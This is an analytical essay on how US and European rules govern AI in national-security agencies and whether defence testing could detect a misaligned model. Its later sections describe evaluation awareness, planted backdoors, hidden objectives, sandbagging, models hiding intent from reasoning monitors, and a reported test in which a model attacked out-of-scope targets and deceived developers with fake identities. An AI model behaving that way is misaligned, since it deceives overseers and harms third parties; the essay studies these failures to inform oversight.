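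Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of its Mythos model, on 9 June 2026. Three days later it cut off every user, and the model stayed offline for about 18 days. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026), the US government had used its export-control powers to forbid foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, so it shut off access for everyone.

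Export controls can apply inside the United States because the law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a forum post, says the order also covered Mythos and applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. It describes this as the first use of export controls on an AI model.

According to the post, the trigger was a narrow jailbreak, a way past the model's safeguards. Michael's account of a jailbroken model put under export controls within two hours is probably about the same episode. The reported concern was that people would misuse Fable 5's skill at finding software weaknesses, with no claim that the model was pursuing its own goals. Anthropic objected that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the government again acted against one developer over a problem that others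 shared.

The order's motive remains uncertain, and *American government takes down Claude Fable*, another post, concludes that outsiders don't know how much the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic contributed to it. The order didn't require American agencies to stop using the model. An agency that used the public service would have lost access as a side effect, but a copy of a Claude model installed on a classified network would have kept running.

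### Whether unverified alignment would be enough

Existing law would let an agency stop using a model solely because nobody can verify its alignment. The agency could let the contract lapse or terminate it for convenience, and the responsible official could decide that the model was too risky for a particular network. None of these steps requires evidence that the model is misaligned. The agency could also treat developers differently from one another, as long as it wasn't punishing one for its speech.

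An attempt to exclude a model under § 3252 would probably fail if the concern were that the model might have acquired bad goals by accident, because no adversary would be involved. The statute would fit better if the agency had evidence that a foreign intelligence service had tampered with the training data.

How § 4713 applies is less clear. The D.C. Circuit has held that training can count as manipulation and that motive doesn't matter, and every developer trains its models. But the case concerned restrictions that Anthropic had built in deliberately. According to Anthropic's petition, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which doesn't naturally describe producing a goal that the developer neither intended nor knows about. A court that defers heavily to the Pentagon might still accept that this is manipulation. The Pentagon would also have to find that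 exclusion was necessary and that milder measures, such as closer supervision or a ban on the riskiest uses, were not reasonably available.

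## Do civilian AI safety rules bind security agencies?

If an American civilian agency relies on AI for important decisions about people and the system doesn't meet basic safety requirements, the agency must stop using it. The rules that impose this duty exempt national security systems, and European law has similar exemptions. An American security agency can drop a model without proving that anything is wrong with it, but public rules seldom require it to do so.

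### What counts as a national security system

Federal law (44 U.S.C. § 3552) defines a national security system mainly by its use. The definition covers systems that involve intelligence, code-making and code-breaking, command of military forces, or equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. It also covers classified systems and those that are critical to a military or intelligence mission. Routine business software, such as payroll and personnel systems, doesn't count as mission-critical.

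The civilian rules can therefore cover one use of a model and not another. Claude was part of a national security system when it analysed intelligence in Maven. On GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified portal, a tool that helped decide promotions would probably count as ordinary personnel software, and the civilian rules would then apply to the Pentagon too. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, has warned agencies that classifying a system as a national security system is not a decision "to make lightly", because federal law limits the grounds for it (OMB, 2024).

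### The civilian rules

The two memoranda on AI that OMB issued in April 2025 both exempt national security systems (Federal Budget IQ, *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction*). *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) governs how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025) sets the rules for buying it.

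The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, or health and safety. The table lists these duties beside the nearest provisions for national security systems. Most of those provisions come from *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026.

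| Duty of a civilian agency | Nearest public equivalent for a national security system |
| --- | --- |
| Test high-impact AI before using it | A general instruction to test, with standard methods due in October 2026 |
| Assess its likely effects in writing | None |
| Monitor it in use | Systems must be "controllable", which includes the ability to monitor them |
| Train operators and provide human oversight | A training curriculum; commanders remain accountable for lawful use |
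| Let affected people appeal | None |
| Seek feedback from users and the public | None |
| List AI uses in an inventory | Exempt |
| Stop using high-impact AI that fails these minimum practices | None |

The most important difference is the duty to suspend a high-impact system until it complies again, which aiforlawyers describes in *A New Playbook for Federal AI Risk and Regulation*. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice, but National Law Review reports that civilian agencies must make their waivers public.

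Even this duty wouldn't require an agency to stop using a model merely because its alignment was unverified. An agency complies if it tests the model, assesses its effects, monitors it and keeps people involved. A model that behaved well whenever it detected a test could pass all these checks.

The exemption made more sense when OMB first wrote it. OMB explained in 2024 that President Biden's executive order on AI required it to exclude national security systems, because a separate memorandum would set "specific AI assurance and risk-management practices" for them. Trump has since revoked the order and replaced the memorandum, but the exemption remains.

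### What governed security agencies until June 2026

In October 2024, the White House issued a separate memorandum, the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25). An accompanying framework banned some uses and set minimum practices for other high-impact ones.

The framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and from taking people out of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only with rigorous testing and trained supervision. They also had to warn readers when an intelligence report was based solely on AI output. Someone reading an AI summary of thousands of intercepted messages, for example, would have known that no analyst had checked it for omissions.

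For high-impact uses, agencies had to assess risks, test the system under realistic conditions and monitor it afterwards. A chief AI officer could waive a requirement in writing, for instance if it would unacceptably impede critical operations. Agencies also had to keep an internal inventory of these uses, which gave overseers a record that was not public.

NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", including the framework. Individual agencies may still have similar policies. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, still prohibits arrests based solely on AI output, and its policy covers its intelligence offices and national security systems. But a revision that took effect in September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the prohibitions, if the exception is consistent with law and governmentwide policy (MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets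 DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*).

### What NSPM-11 requires

The new memorandum requires agencies to give national-security staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay" and to ensure that every AI technology they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Companies must not be able to disable or materially change a model that a mission depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.

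Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, including contracts where the company is only a subcontractor. They can make exceptions for up to a year at a time, but must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's policies to reach developers mainly as contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026).

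Much of the detail was still to come in a governance policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both due on 3 September. The White House wanted the policy to be as consistent as possible with the civilian rules, including M-25-21, but only "to the extent appropriate". By contrast, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* sets cybersecurity requirements for national security systems that equal or exceed the civilian ones. The government could have taken the same approach to AI, with stricter rules for the more dangerous systems, but so far it hasn't publicly done so.

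Readers disagree about whether the memorandum loosens or tightens controls on AI. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, argues that it "pays lip service" to constitutional rights while speeding up adoption. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees it as part of a more cautious turn by an administration that had placed relatively few limits on AI companies. Both readings have support in the text, which requires controllable systems and quick access to them but doesn't explain what an agency should do if it can't have both.

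### Autonomous weapons and the defence authorization acts

The Department of Defense has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, as well as some less autonomous ones. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The weapons must go through realistic testing, and senior officials must review most fully autonomous designs before development and again before fielding. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the 2023 revision left the core of the policy unchanged.

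Most uses of frontier models seem to fall outside this directive. A model that summarises reports or suggests targets to an analyst doesn't attack anything itself, and the directive exempts cyber capabilities. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. If the Pentagon adopted that definition, some of the models inside Maven might need the senior reviews.

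NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to revise the directive. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order, worried that a quick rewrite could shorten testing or weaken commanders' control over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July, and no new version seems to have come out since.

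Congress has acted through the annual defence authorization acts, mostly by calling for reports and the creation of new bodies. The act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it changes Directive 3000.09. The 2025 act made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, so part of the old framework's nuclear rule survives in law.

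The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, orders the Pentagon to set up a team to write a common method for assessing AI models, including their performance, security and ethical principles. The AI Futures Steering Committee must study more advanced systems, including artificial general intelligence, and how the Pentagon should oversee them. The act also bars the Pentagon from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek because of its origin, but it doesn't set a level of alignment evidence that American models must reach.

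### The European exemptions

The European Union's AI Act is binding law with heavy fines, but Article 2(3) exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers any type of user, so a private contractor doing intelligence work is exempt just as a ministry is. The article also preserves member states' powers over national security.

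The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty excludes national defence entirely. Governments also don't have to apply it when protecting their national security interests, although it records an understanding that they will still respect international law and democratic institutions. The United States signed the treaty under President Biden but has not ratified it.

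### One model sold to both kinds of customer

Suppose a developer sells the same model to a benefits agency, which uses it to help decide disability claims, and to an intelligence agency, which uses it to summarise intercepts. The benefits agency must test and monitor the model. If the agency finds that the model misreports medical evidence, it must correct the problem or stop using the model. No public rule requires the intelligence agency to do the same, or to ask what the benefits agency found.

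The US rules impose duties on agencies and reach developers only through contracts. National Law Review notes that civilian contracts must let the agency regularly monitor and evaluate the system's performance and risks. Requirements for "unbiased" AI also reach vendors through contracts. The Vanguard USA reports that OMB wants vendors to face termination for default if they refuse to correct a violation, but only encourages agencies to apply these requirements to national security systems.

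State law can regulate AI developers directly. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". A developer would still have duties for the model it sells to the public, but probably not for lawful military uses of that model.

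The EU's AI Act regulates AI models separately from the systems built with them. Developers who put the most capable general-purpose models on the European market must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties still apply if a developer also sells the model to an army, because it isn't supplying the model exclusively for defence. The army's own use is exempt. A version made only for security customers, such as Claude Gov, could fall outside the Act if the developer never offered it for civilian use in Europe.

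Security agencies may therefore benefit from tests that civilian law required, as long as their version closely resembles the one the developer tested.

### The case for exemption and its critics

Secrecy is the most obvious reason to exempt security agencies. A public list of their AI uses could show an adversary what they collect and which model to attack. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) excludes from its inventory any AI in a national security system or within the intelligence community. Speed is another reason, since a public consultation before each new use could take longer than the operation the AI was needed for. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy puts speed first. Defenders of the exemption can add that security agencies already answer to inspectors general, congressional committees and, for some surveillance, a special court.

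These are good reasons to keep some records secret and to allow emergency exceptions, but they don't explain why an agency should have no duty to stop using a system that fails basic checks. The 2024 framework already protected secrecy by keeping inventories inside the government.

Without a public record, outsiders can't tell whether the separate oversight works. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, said of the Homeland Security waiver that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." He criticised the waiver because it requires no independent review or notice to Congress and never expires.

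Overseers also need people who understand the technology. Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, has since built up a technology team, but it needs access to the classified systems. An inspector general without technical staff can confirm that an agency completed its risk assessment, but would struggle to judge its quality.

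### Whether any rule requires evidence of alignment

None of these rules requires security agencies to have evidence that a system is aligned before they use it. NSPM-11 comes closest because it calls for steerability, which it defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues chosen objectives. This is similar to what AI researchers mean by alignment. But agencies must assure only that a system is *designed* to be steerable. Every frontier developer could claim to meet that standard because it trains its models toward chosen objectives, although none can show that the training produced the intended goals.

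The memorandum could still lead to a stricter test, because it orders research on steerability and standard testing methods, and those methods could specify what evidence a developer must provide. Its contract-termination rule is less suited to the problem because it concerns a company's repeated conduct rather than its model's goals.

The restriction on outside control could also delay the withdrawal of a misaligned model. A developer that discovered the problem after delivery would need the government's agreement to disable the model or materially change it. This protects soldiers from a supplier disabling the model during an operation, but it leaves the decision with an agency that may depend on the model and know less about it than the developer does.

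The preamble to the EU's AI Act, a civilian law, includes problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that general-purpose models may pose. Under the EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, they assess the risk of losing control of a model and release it only if they judge the overall risk acceptable. Developers largely assess for themselves whether they meet this condition for selling a model, and it doesn't bind a security agency that uses the model.

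One recent Pentagon rule doesn't depend on trusting the model. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September developers must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input". They must review it about as rigorously as human-written code, and a person must approve changes to functions that matter for security or safety. They must also record which models and versions they used, so they can trace affected software if a model later proves faulty. Reviewers can miss a well-hidden flaw, but they have the whole program in front of them, while an analyst reading an AI summary doesn't have all the source material.

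## Could defence testing detect a misaligned model?

Defence testing can catch a model that misbehaves during tests, but it would probably miss one that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, because testers judge a model mainly by the behaviour they observe. The Pentagon is also short of people for this work, and its December 2024 manual for testing AI in realistic conditions left out generative models.

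### From requirements to monitoring

Test and evaluation is the defence process for checking that a system meets its requirements and works in realistic conditions. Suppose the Army wants a model to summarise intercepted messages. The office in charge would first write requirements, preferably with numbers, such as that the summaries must include 98 per cent of the messages an experienced analyst would flag. It could also require the model to pursue its users' goals when nobody is watching, but there is no agreed test for that.

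Developmental testing happens while engineers are still building the system and can fix the problems they find. For example, they might run the summariser on messages with known answers, adjust it and run it again. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers this stage.

Operational testing checks whether a system works for its real users in realistic operational conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to keep a set of test data that the developers never see. Testers measure how accurate the system is, how often it performs unintended tasks, and whether users notice when it behaves unexpectedly. They also attack it, for example by corrupting its data. A model that regularly exceeded its instructions would have trouble passing these tests.

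However, the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding good results. Frontier models are generative, and their developers use reinforcement learning heavily. The Pentagon planned to update the manual once it had mature methods for testing such systems.

Security accreditation looks for ways that attackers could get in or data could leak. The agency should then monitor the system in use. The manual calls for a monitoring plan, support for automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version.

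| Stage | What testers look for | A misaligned model that could still pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements | Targets they can measure | Any model, if no target concerns its goals |
| Developmental testing | Faults, judged against the specification | One that does well on every test task |
| Operational testing | Performance with real users in realistic conditions | One that can tell an exercise from an operation |
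| Security accreditation | Openings for attackers and leaks of data | One that misuses only the access it already has |
| Monitoring in use | Falling accuracy and unexpected behaviour | One that omits things nobody will look up |

Monitoring is the least certain stage in practice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KIOS's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, so their teams may still decide this.

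### What ChatGPT Mil's testing covered

ChatGPT Mil reached GenAI.mil nearly seven months after OpenAI announced it. In June, an OpenAI manager expected it to go live in July, Edwards (2026) reported in *OpenAI to Launch ChatGPT on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in July*.

The Defense Information Systems Agency and the NSA are involved in the portal's security tests, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). The tests led to accreditation at Impact Level 5. Vincent describes the Impact Levels as a way to ensure that cloud services that host data are safe and comply with policy.

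The accreditation therefore mostly concerns the environment around the model, such as who can log in and where the data goes. Testers may also have tried to trick ChatGPT into revealing another user's files, but that would test its resistance to attackers rather than its alignment. Neither the Pentagon nor OpenAI appears to have published any test of ChatGPT Mil's alignment.

In the California case, Anthropic gave evidence about tests before installation, which suggests that the Pentagon may have done more testing than it has disclosed. Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, told DefenseScoop that officials should have been more open about working with the four developers to understand their testing, and he thought they could do this without revealing anything sensitive.

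### The Pentagon's capacity to test

Congress created an independent office for operational testing in 1983, after scandals that included the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end contractor support within seven days. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the 126 posts were filled.

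The office has since recovered to 45 civilian posts. According to figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the office's cyber assessment programme is almost back to its old size, with nine posts instead of ten, while land warfare has five instead of 19. The office also lost its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

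The size of the cut depends on the starting figure. GAO's breakdown by area adds up to 89 posts before the order, while Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) lists 82 civilians on the staff at that time. On these figures, the office now has between a third and just over half of its former civilian staff.

The number of weapon programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended. GAO found that the loss of a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and that staff had less secure space for classified work. By the end of July 2026 the office had taken its unclassified annual reports off its website, according to a letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). GAO identified a higher risk of undocumented faults in new weapons but no confirmed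 case. The military services also have their own test teams.

Hegseth's argument for faster testing is a serious one, since soldiers can die while they wait for a weapon that works. He said in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument is stronger for a drone, whose faults usually become obvious when it crashes, than for a model that might leave out intelligence without anyone noticing. *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2025) proposes modern testing tools alongside experienced staff. Schmidt and Guertin were the last two permanent directors of the test office, and Schmidt approved the manual that excludes generative AI.

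The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its 10 authorised posts as of February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The War on the Rocks commentary *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* argues that no Pentagon office can independently evaluate generative AI at the necessary scale and that the department relies on benchmarks from vendors.

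The same commentary criticises the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy for requiring the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. ChatGPT Mil took far longer, so the department may not be meeting that target. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks*, similarly objected that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the four contracts of 2025 had allowed.

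### How many clean trials are enough?

More staff would help, but even many successful trials can't rule out rare failures. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of tasks, its chance of completing *n* independent tasks without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence. For small *p*, this rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

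After 300 clean trials, testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. If each of the six million pages that Maven processes a day counts as one task, the bounds allow this many failures:

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day the bound still allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 60,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 6,000 |
| 3 million | One in a million | 6 |

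A computer could run three million short trials fairly easily, but someone has to know the right answers. If an analyst needed five minutes to check each trial, checking them all would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. Strictly speaking, testers would also have to start again with every new version of the model.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble live work. Asking the same question in 300 slightly different ways gives much less information than asking 300 separate questions. A clean record on Russian messages about fuel deliveries would be weak evidence of how the model handles Chinese messages about submarines.

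### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make tests understate how often the model misbehaves in live work. Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction *f* of live tasks but always behaves well when it recognises a test, which it does on a fraction *r* of test tasks. Testers then see it fail at a rate of only *f* × (1 − *r*). If *n* trials show no failures, the upper bound on the live failure rate is about 3 / (*n* × (1 − *r*)).

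If the model recognises a fifth of the tests, 300 clean trials still bound its live failure rate at about 1.3 per cent. If it recognises 99 per cent of them, the formula gives a bound of 100 per cent, so the trials rule out nothing. Testers would then need about 30,000 clean trials to get back to a 1 per cent bound. If the model recognises every test, no number of trials is enough.

A cautious model would be even harder to catch. It could misbehave only when it was confident that the work was real, so testers would see no failures even if the model often couldn't tell tests from real work.

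In an OpenAI training run in 2025, evaluation awareness rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. That rate alone would barely weaken the bound. But such measurements rely on what a model writes in its reasoning, so they miss cases where it recognises a test without writing so. The increase also suggests that further training may make tests less informative.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined whether this recognition changes behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and experiments showed that this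 awareness made covert actions less likely. Part of the drop may therefore have come from the model recognising the tests, and the researchers could not tell how much of it would carry over to live use.

### Experiments with hidden behaviour

Researchers can measure how well testing works by planting a bad behaviour in a model and checking whether the tests reveal it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through standard safety training, especially in the largest models.

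One of their methods, adversarial training, made detection harder. The researchers searched for prompts that made the model misbehave and trained it not to misbehave on them. The model learned to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in their tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

Later that year Anthropic researchers found a possible way to catch such models. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that a simple statistical classifier could predict almost perfectly whether a model was about to misbehave, using the model's internal activity as it processed a prompt. The researchers cautioned that a planted behaviour may leave a clearer trace than a goal that develops by accident during training.

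*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could find a hidden objective in a model. The researchers trained the model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated it without knowing what they were looking for. The three teams with access to the model's internal settings and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model questions and did not find it.

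Under the Pentagon's manual, testers should seek access to a developer's training data, model settings and training methods, roughly what the successful teams had. But the manual excludes generative AI, and the Pentagon has not said publicly whether its agreements with frontier developers give testers the same access.

*AuditBench* (2026) tested auditing methods on a larger scale, using 56 models with planted behaviours such as secret loyalty to a country. Asking the models about these behaviours did not reveal them. An automated investigator found some, but its success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained each model. Tools that worked well in isolation did not always help the investigator reach the right answer. Automated audits could make searching for hidden behaviours less work, but an agency can't yet treat an audit that finds nothing as proof that a model has none.

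A model might also hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. An intelligence agency might clear a model for a sensitive network because the model did badly on hacking tests, when it had held back. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which a red team of three or four people built models that concealed their abilities, and a blue team of the same size tried to identify those models.

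To win clearly, the blue team had to be at least 90 per cent confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, no more than 50 per cent confident that any innocent one was, and support its accusations with evidence that a referee could follow. It could not reliably separate the two groups. Training the models briefly on correct answers brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved innocent models too. An agency could use this training to find out what a model can do, but a jump in the model's scores wouldn't prove that it had been hiding anything.

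These experiments show that a model can pass ordinary tests with a serious hidden flaw. But people planted the behaviour in every case, so the experiments can't show how often misalignment arises by itself, and planted behaviour could be easier or harder to find than natural misalignment.

### What outside testers found in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. It put Astra in a simulated security test and set limits on which systems the model could attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyber attacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people will install:

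| Model | Runs with a completed attack outside the permitted scope |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. AISI then rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets.

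The results are less clear evidence about Astra's goals. Unlike the older models, Astra often asked for permission first, and it received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Astra may have misread the reply because doing so was convenient, but a badly designed reply could also mislead an eager and well-meaning model.

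AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results, because Astra may have behaved differently after noticing that its surroundings were artificial. It might have attacked freely because nothing seemed real, or held back because testers seemed to be watching. AISI thought Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation, partly because of earlier incidents with other systems.

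The reasoning transcripts helped AISI interpret what it saw. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that a model monitoring another model's reasoning caught much more cheating than one that saw only its actions. But when the OpenAI researchers penalised the monitored model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning and kept cheating. An agency that relies on such monitoring therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model. Monitors can also miss harm that a model spreads over many harmless-looking steps, and a model used as a monitor may share the blind spots of the model it monitors.

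AISI's tests of ability have a different weakness. In December, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building and had expected to withstand every model released in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of the network in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI stressed that its tests show only the minimum a model can do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that real networks may also be harder to attack, since the simulated one had no security staff to respond and a faulty router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

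AISI's experts built that network and still misjudged how long it would hold. A defence test office with fewer specialists could easily make the same mistake about a model it is about to install.

### The case for testing

Testing is still useful because it is good at finding unreliable models, which are a more familiar danger than secretly disloyal ones. In 2024 evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to War on the Rocks. In its experiments with Astra, AISI also caught a model overstepping its instructions before the public could use it.

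AISI used information from earlier incidents to assess Astra and believes it can greatly expand these methods, though it called the detection of entirely new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question". Safeguards against misuse have also improved. AISI's December 2025 review found that its experts needed several hours to find a general way past a model's safety rules, up from minutes previously, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

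Interpretability research, which studies models' internal workings, may reduce the problem of evaluation awareness. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test. Misaligned behaviour increased somewhat, which suggests that ordinary tests had made the model look better aligned than it was. An agency with the same access to a model's internals could do this in its own tests, though it couldn't be certain that it had found all the relevant patterns.

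Security agencies can also test models on real material, which most outside testers lack. A classified red team could give a model genuine intercepts from an old operation whose outcome is known, on the same network where the model would later work. It could also run a new model on today's traffic alongside the one already in use, without acting on the new model's results. Such tests would contain far fewer of the artificial details that let a model recognise a simulation. Agencies have not published results showing how well this works with frontier models.

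Agencies can also check live work. Analysts could pick 300 of last month's summaries at random and compare each one with all the source messages. Because the summaries were picked after the model had produced them in normal use, it couldn't have treated them differently from the rest. If the analysts find no serious omissions, the 3/*n* rule again bounds the failure rate for that month at about 1 per cent. This is probably the best use of a small testing staff, but it can't catch a model that would misbehave only after something that hasn't happened yet, such as a war with a particular country.

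### How much a clean result should change an official's mind

Suppose an official who must decide whether to approve a model thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it is sound, an 8 per cent chance that it is unreliable and fails on 2 per cent of tasks, and a 2 per cent chance that it is misaligned but behaves perfectly in every test. These figures are invented. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities on new evidence, gives the following results:

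| Possibility | Before testing | After 300 clean trials | After 3 million clean trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 90% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Unreliable | 8% | 0.02% | Almost 0 |
| Misaligned and hiding it | 2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

The first 300 trials are worth running because they almost eliminate the estimated chance that the model is unreliable. The estimated chance of hidden misalignment rises slightly, because the official has ruled out most of the alternatives. The next 2,999,700 trials make almost no difference to either estimate.

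A failed test would be much more informative than a passed one. If the model hid intelligence from its testers even once, the official would have a specific reason to restrict it or stop using it.

The official can lower the 2.2 per cent only with evidence that would probably look different if the model were misaligned. An audit with access to the model's internal settings and training data might provide it. If such an audit had a 60 per cent chance of detecting a misaligned model and never flagged a sound one, a clean result would reduce the 2.2 per cent to about 0.9 per cent. Nobody has yet measured how often an audit would detect a frontier model whose hidden goals arose by accident.

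## Does counterintelligence culture make agencies wary of AI models?

Counterintelligence staff, who protect an agency from spies, assume that a trusted insider may be disloyal. An agency can't prove that an officer is loyal, just as testers can't prove that a model is aligned. The agency still gives the officer secrets, but it uses checks and limits access to contain the harm if it has misjudged the person. Agencies that treat AI the same way are more likely to restrict what a model can access than to stop using it.

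### Which practices carry over to a model

Before someone gets a security clearance, investigators look into their jobs, debts and foreign contacts, and interview people who know them. A model has no life history to investigate. The nearest equivalent is a record of how the developer trained it, and security agencies have begun to ask for one. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the NSA and its allies, advises organisations to trace where training data came from and to sign every change to it cryptographically. It also calls for developers to certify that the training data contained no *known* compromised material, which a developer that trained on much of the public web can do honestly without having read most of the data.

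An agency can examine a model in ways it could never examine an officer. It can copy the model, put the copies through thousands of invented situations, and reset them after each one. This advantage shrinks if the model can tell that the situations are invented.

The need-to-know rule limits people to the information their job requires, and compartments divide secrets into sets with separate access lists. Both practices also suit AI agents well. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the NSA and agencies from Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends giving each agent its own identity and the fewest permissions it can work with. It also recommends keeping risky agents in separate parts of the network and preventing agents from changing the logs of their own actions.

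Compartments may work better on models than on people. An officer who moves to a new post still remembers what she read in the old one, but a model carries nothing from one compartment to the next unless someone trains it on the files or gives it a shared memory. Neither practice helps much if a model leaves important intelligence out of its summaries, though, because it needs access to the intelligence to summarise it.

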